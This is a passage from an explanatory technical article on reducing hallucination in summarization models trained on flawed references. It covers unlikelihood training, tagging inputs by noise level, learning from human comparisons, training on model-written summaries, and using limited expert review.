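One XSum article reports funding for a new cancer research centre in Manchester but does not give the amount. Ordinary BART produced six candidate summaries with six different amounts, from £1.2m to £5m. The journalist's summary gave £12.8m. The new model wrote only that details of the centre had been revealed. That is faithful, but it leaves out the funding along with the amount, even though the article mentions the funding.

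On human-labelled summaries, the model rejected 78% of false entities, but also 13% of entities that the article supported and 25% of true additions. When people compared summaries of 150 articles for faithfulness, they preferred the model's in 39% of cases and ordinary BART's in 23%. The method still relies on high losses to identify unsupported text, so Cao and colleagues warn that it may reject sound but difficult material, such as a figure the model has to calculate.

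A developer who already knows which words are unsupported can penalize them directly. For those words, unlikelihood training replaces the usual loss of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives the word, with −log(1 − *q*). The loss is then 3.3 bits if the model gives an unsupported word a probability of 90%, but only 0.15 bits at 10%.

*Leveraging Entailment Judgements in Cross-Lingual Summarisation* (Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) compared this with milder treatments of the same data. The models read a Wikipedia article in one language and wrote its introduction in English. An automatic checker marked the reference sentences that the article did not support. Annotators rated summaries of 20 articles per language on a scale of 1 to 4.

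| Treatment of unsupported sentences | Faithfulness, French | Faithfulness, Chinese | Covers reference's main points, French | Covers reference's main points, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on them as usual | 2.10 | 2.06 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| Remove the whole pair | 2.15 | 2.23 | 1.86 | 2.15 |
| Ignore the sentence | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.11 | 2.33 |
| Penalize the sentence | 2.96 | 3.11 | 2.26 | 2.36 |

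Removing training pairs achieved little, and penalizing the bad sentences through unlikelihood training worked best. But the sample is small, the annotators had poor agreement on faithfulness, and the researchers supplied one of the three ratings. The best version also gave the model labels marking which references were faithful, so unlikelihood training may not account for all of the improvement.

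Such labels can help by themselves. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, trained a model to turn tables of facts about people into the opening sentences of their Wikipedia biographies. She sorted the training examples into five equal groups by how much unsupported text they contained, and put a tag in front of each input to show its group. When the model wrote new sentences, she always gave it the tag for the group with the least unsupported text.

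She used two methods to estimate how much of a reference the table does not support. The first measures the share of words in the reference that do not appear in the table. The second compares the probabilities that two models give each word, when only one of them can see the table. If the table gives a person's profession but not their nationality, the model that sees it will give "writer" a high probability where the reference says "French". The model without the table may give "French" a higher probability than the first model does, which suggests that the word did not come from the table.

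Raters judged 51% of the ordinary model's sentences fully faithful, compared with 76% for the first method and 66% for the second. The second method's sentences still covered about 4.5 facts from the table on average, as many as the ordinary model's. Training only on the cleanest fifth of the data gave much poorer coverage. This makes tagging attractive when clean references are scarce, although a table of facts is much easier to check than a long document.

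Choubey and colleagues also kept the noisy examples, but used them as a warning. They trained BART on all of XSum, then trained one copy further on clean pairs and another on noisy pairs. If *B*, *C* and *N* are the numerical weights of these three models, the final model is

$$B + \alpha\,(C - N)$$

The subtraction is meant to isolate what makes the clean model more faithful, and α sets how much of it to add. The method increased training time by at most 14% and didn't slow the finished model down. The share of XSum summaries in which an automatic checker found no errors rose from 35% to 41%. ROUGE hardly changed because the researchers chose α to keep the drop within 1%. People found the new summary more faithful for 19 of 100 articles and less faithful for 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

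### Training on comparisons

All the methods so far treat the expert's text as something to imitate, at least in part. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained a model to write summaries that people prefer. They used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where many writers add a short summary of their own post.

They first fine-tuned a model on these summaries in the usual way. Hired labellers then read posts and chose the better of two summaries, which could come from models or from the original poster. The team collected 64,832 such comparisons and used them to train a reward model, which gives each summary a score, *r*. Its loss for a comparison is

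$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one summary scores 2 points higher than another, the reward model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then trained the summarizer to earn high scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the version that had imitated the references.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human comparisons of summaries wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate reference summaries, the figure was 43%. A bad reference does less damage when training uses comparisons because labellers can prefer another summary to it, whereas ordinary training rewards the model for copying it.

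Comparisons bring in the labellers' preferences and mistakes. The new summaries were longer than the posters', and controlling for length lowered labellers' preference for them by about 5 percentage points. In an earlier project, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and their labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

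A Reddit post takes only a minute or two to read. A labeller comparing two summaries of a 13,000-word judgment may not read the judgment closely, and would then tend to prefer whichever sounds more complete.

### Training on model-written summaries

Another way to avoid the experts' errors is to train on summaries written by models instead. Huang and colleagues built a training set of 111,897 summaries by four open models and had GPT-4o mark the errors. They trained a model on the unmarked summaries in the usual way and tried three methods of discouraging it from producing the marked passages. Unlikelihood training was the most reliable of the three. Reversing the ordinary loss helped a little at a very low weight, but at higher weights the model stopped writing coherent text.

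These marks can flag misreadings, which cleaning human references did little to reduce in the news and hospital experiments. In one test conversation, Robert offers to collect some balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on the unmarked summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address, while the version with unlikelihood training got it right.

The measured gains were small. On conversations, Llama 3.1 8B's average score for consistency with the source rose from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5. GPT-4o both marked the training data and gave these scores, so any kind of error it misses would survive training and go uncounted in the test. A separate checker also showed an improvement, but a third measure mostly didn't. Huang and colleagues say the reliability of GPT-4o's marks remains an open question. Flores and Cohan had a related problem with GPT-4, which missed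 the unsupported dates in the Cochrane summaries.

### Omissions and shared habits

Most of these methods detect content that shouldn't be in the summary. Suppose nine out of ten headnotes drop "written" from a rule about written notice, and nine out of ten omit the ruling on the tenant's carelessness. The table shows what each remedy would probably do, judging by how it works. Nobody seems to have tested them side by side on errors like these.

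| Remedy | Ruling on carelessness omitted | "Written" dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Entity filter | Keeps the headnote | Keeps the headnote |
| Entailment filter | Keeps the headnote | Removes it if the checker notices the missing condition |
| Loss truncation | Keeps it, and may discard the rare headnote that includes the ruling | Keeps it, and may discard the rare headnote that says "written" |
| Penalizing marked passages | Nothing to mark | Helps if the checker marks the rule |
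| Human comparisons | Helps if the labeller has read the opinion and a better summary is on offer | Helps unless the labeller also takes "written" for granted |
| Model-written summaries | Replaces the editors' omissions with the model's | Replaces the editors' habits with the model's |

Loss truncation could make both problems worse. Once a model has learned the editors' habit of dropping "written", its loss at that point is 0.15 bits for a headnote that drops the word and 3.3 bits for one that keeps it. The accurate headnote is therefore more likely to exceed the cut-off.

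Automatic label correction carries a similar risk. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on labels that are probably correct and uses it to estimate how often each true label turns into each wrong one. It then gradually blends the model's predictions into the original labels, which removed about 25% of the errors in the paper's datasets on average.

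They warn that if the early predictions are wrong, such methods can amplify their own mistakes, so they wait until training has settled before changing any labels. Waiting doesn't help if the model has learned the experts' mistake. If radiologists miss 60% of small tumours, a well-trained model will predict "no tumour" for those X-rays, and the method may then replace the correct labels from radiologists who found one. The method also estimates a single error rate for each diagnosis, so it can't account for radiologists missing small tumours more often than large ones.

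Having labellers compare summaries is the most promising remedy for omissions. Stiennon and colleagues' model improved most on coverage of the post's important information, because labellers who had read the post could see what was missing. The labellers must know which information is important, however. Hired readers can judge a summary of a post about a first date, but they probably can't tell whether a headnote leaves out a condition that changes the law.

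### How to spend a few expert hours

A team with little expert time should have its experts look first for omissions and missing conditions, and use software to check names and dates. The expert should read the source exactly as the model will receive it and list what a summary needs to include before opening the reference summary. Seeing the reference summary first could make its omissions look natural.

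In Hegselmann and colleagues' work on hospital summaries, each reader spent about 36 hours on 100 summaries, or 22 minutes per summary. At that rate, 20 hours would cover about 55 references, though court opinions would take longer. If an error affects one reference in 20, a random sample of 55 has a 94% chance of including it at least once. An error confined to an uncommon kind of case could easily be missed, so the team should include several examples of each kind, such as small tumours or bankruptcy rulings.

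Errors that recur in the same words are easy to fix once someone has noticed them. A text search can find every sentence in Cochrane summaries about how current the evidence is, and the team can then delete the sentence or add the date to the source. Deleting comparisons from X-ray reports before training nearly eliminated invented comparisons in the model's output. If the expert finds that important material is missing, filtering can't restore it, and the team needs new summaries or comparisons by people who have read the source.

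The team should also set aside a few hours to test whether it needs to train on the references at all. Experts can compare summaries of the same new cases by a prompted model and a fine-tuned one, checking both against the source without knowing which model wrote which. In Seethakantha and colleagues' study, clinicians who did this for discharge instructions found about twice as many errors after fine-tuning on clinicians' text. The study tested one small model on one task, so another team may get a different result, but a similar test on 20 or 30 cases would show whether the references are doing obvious harm.
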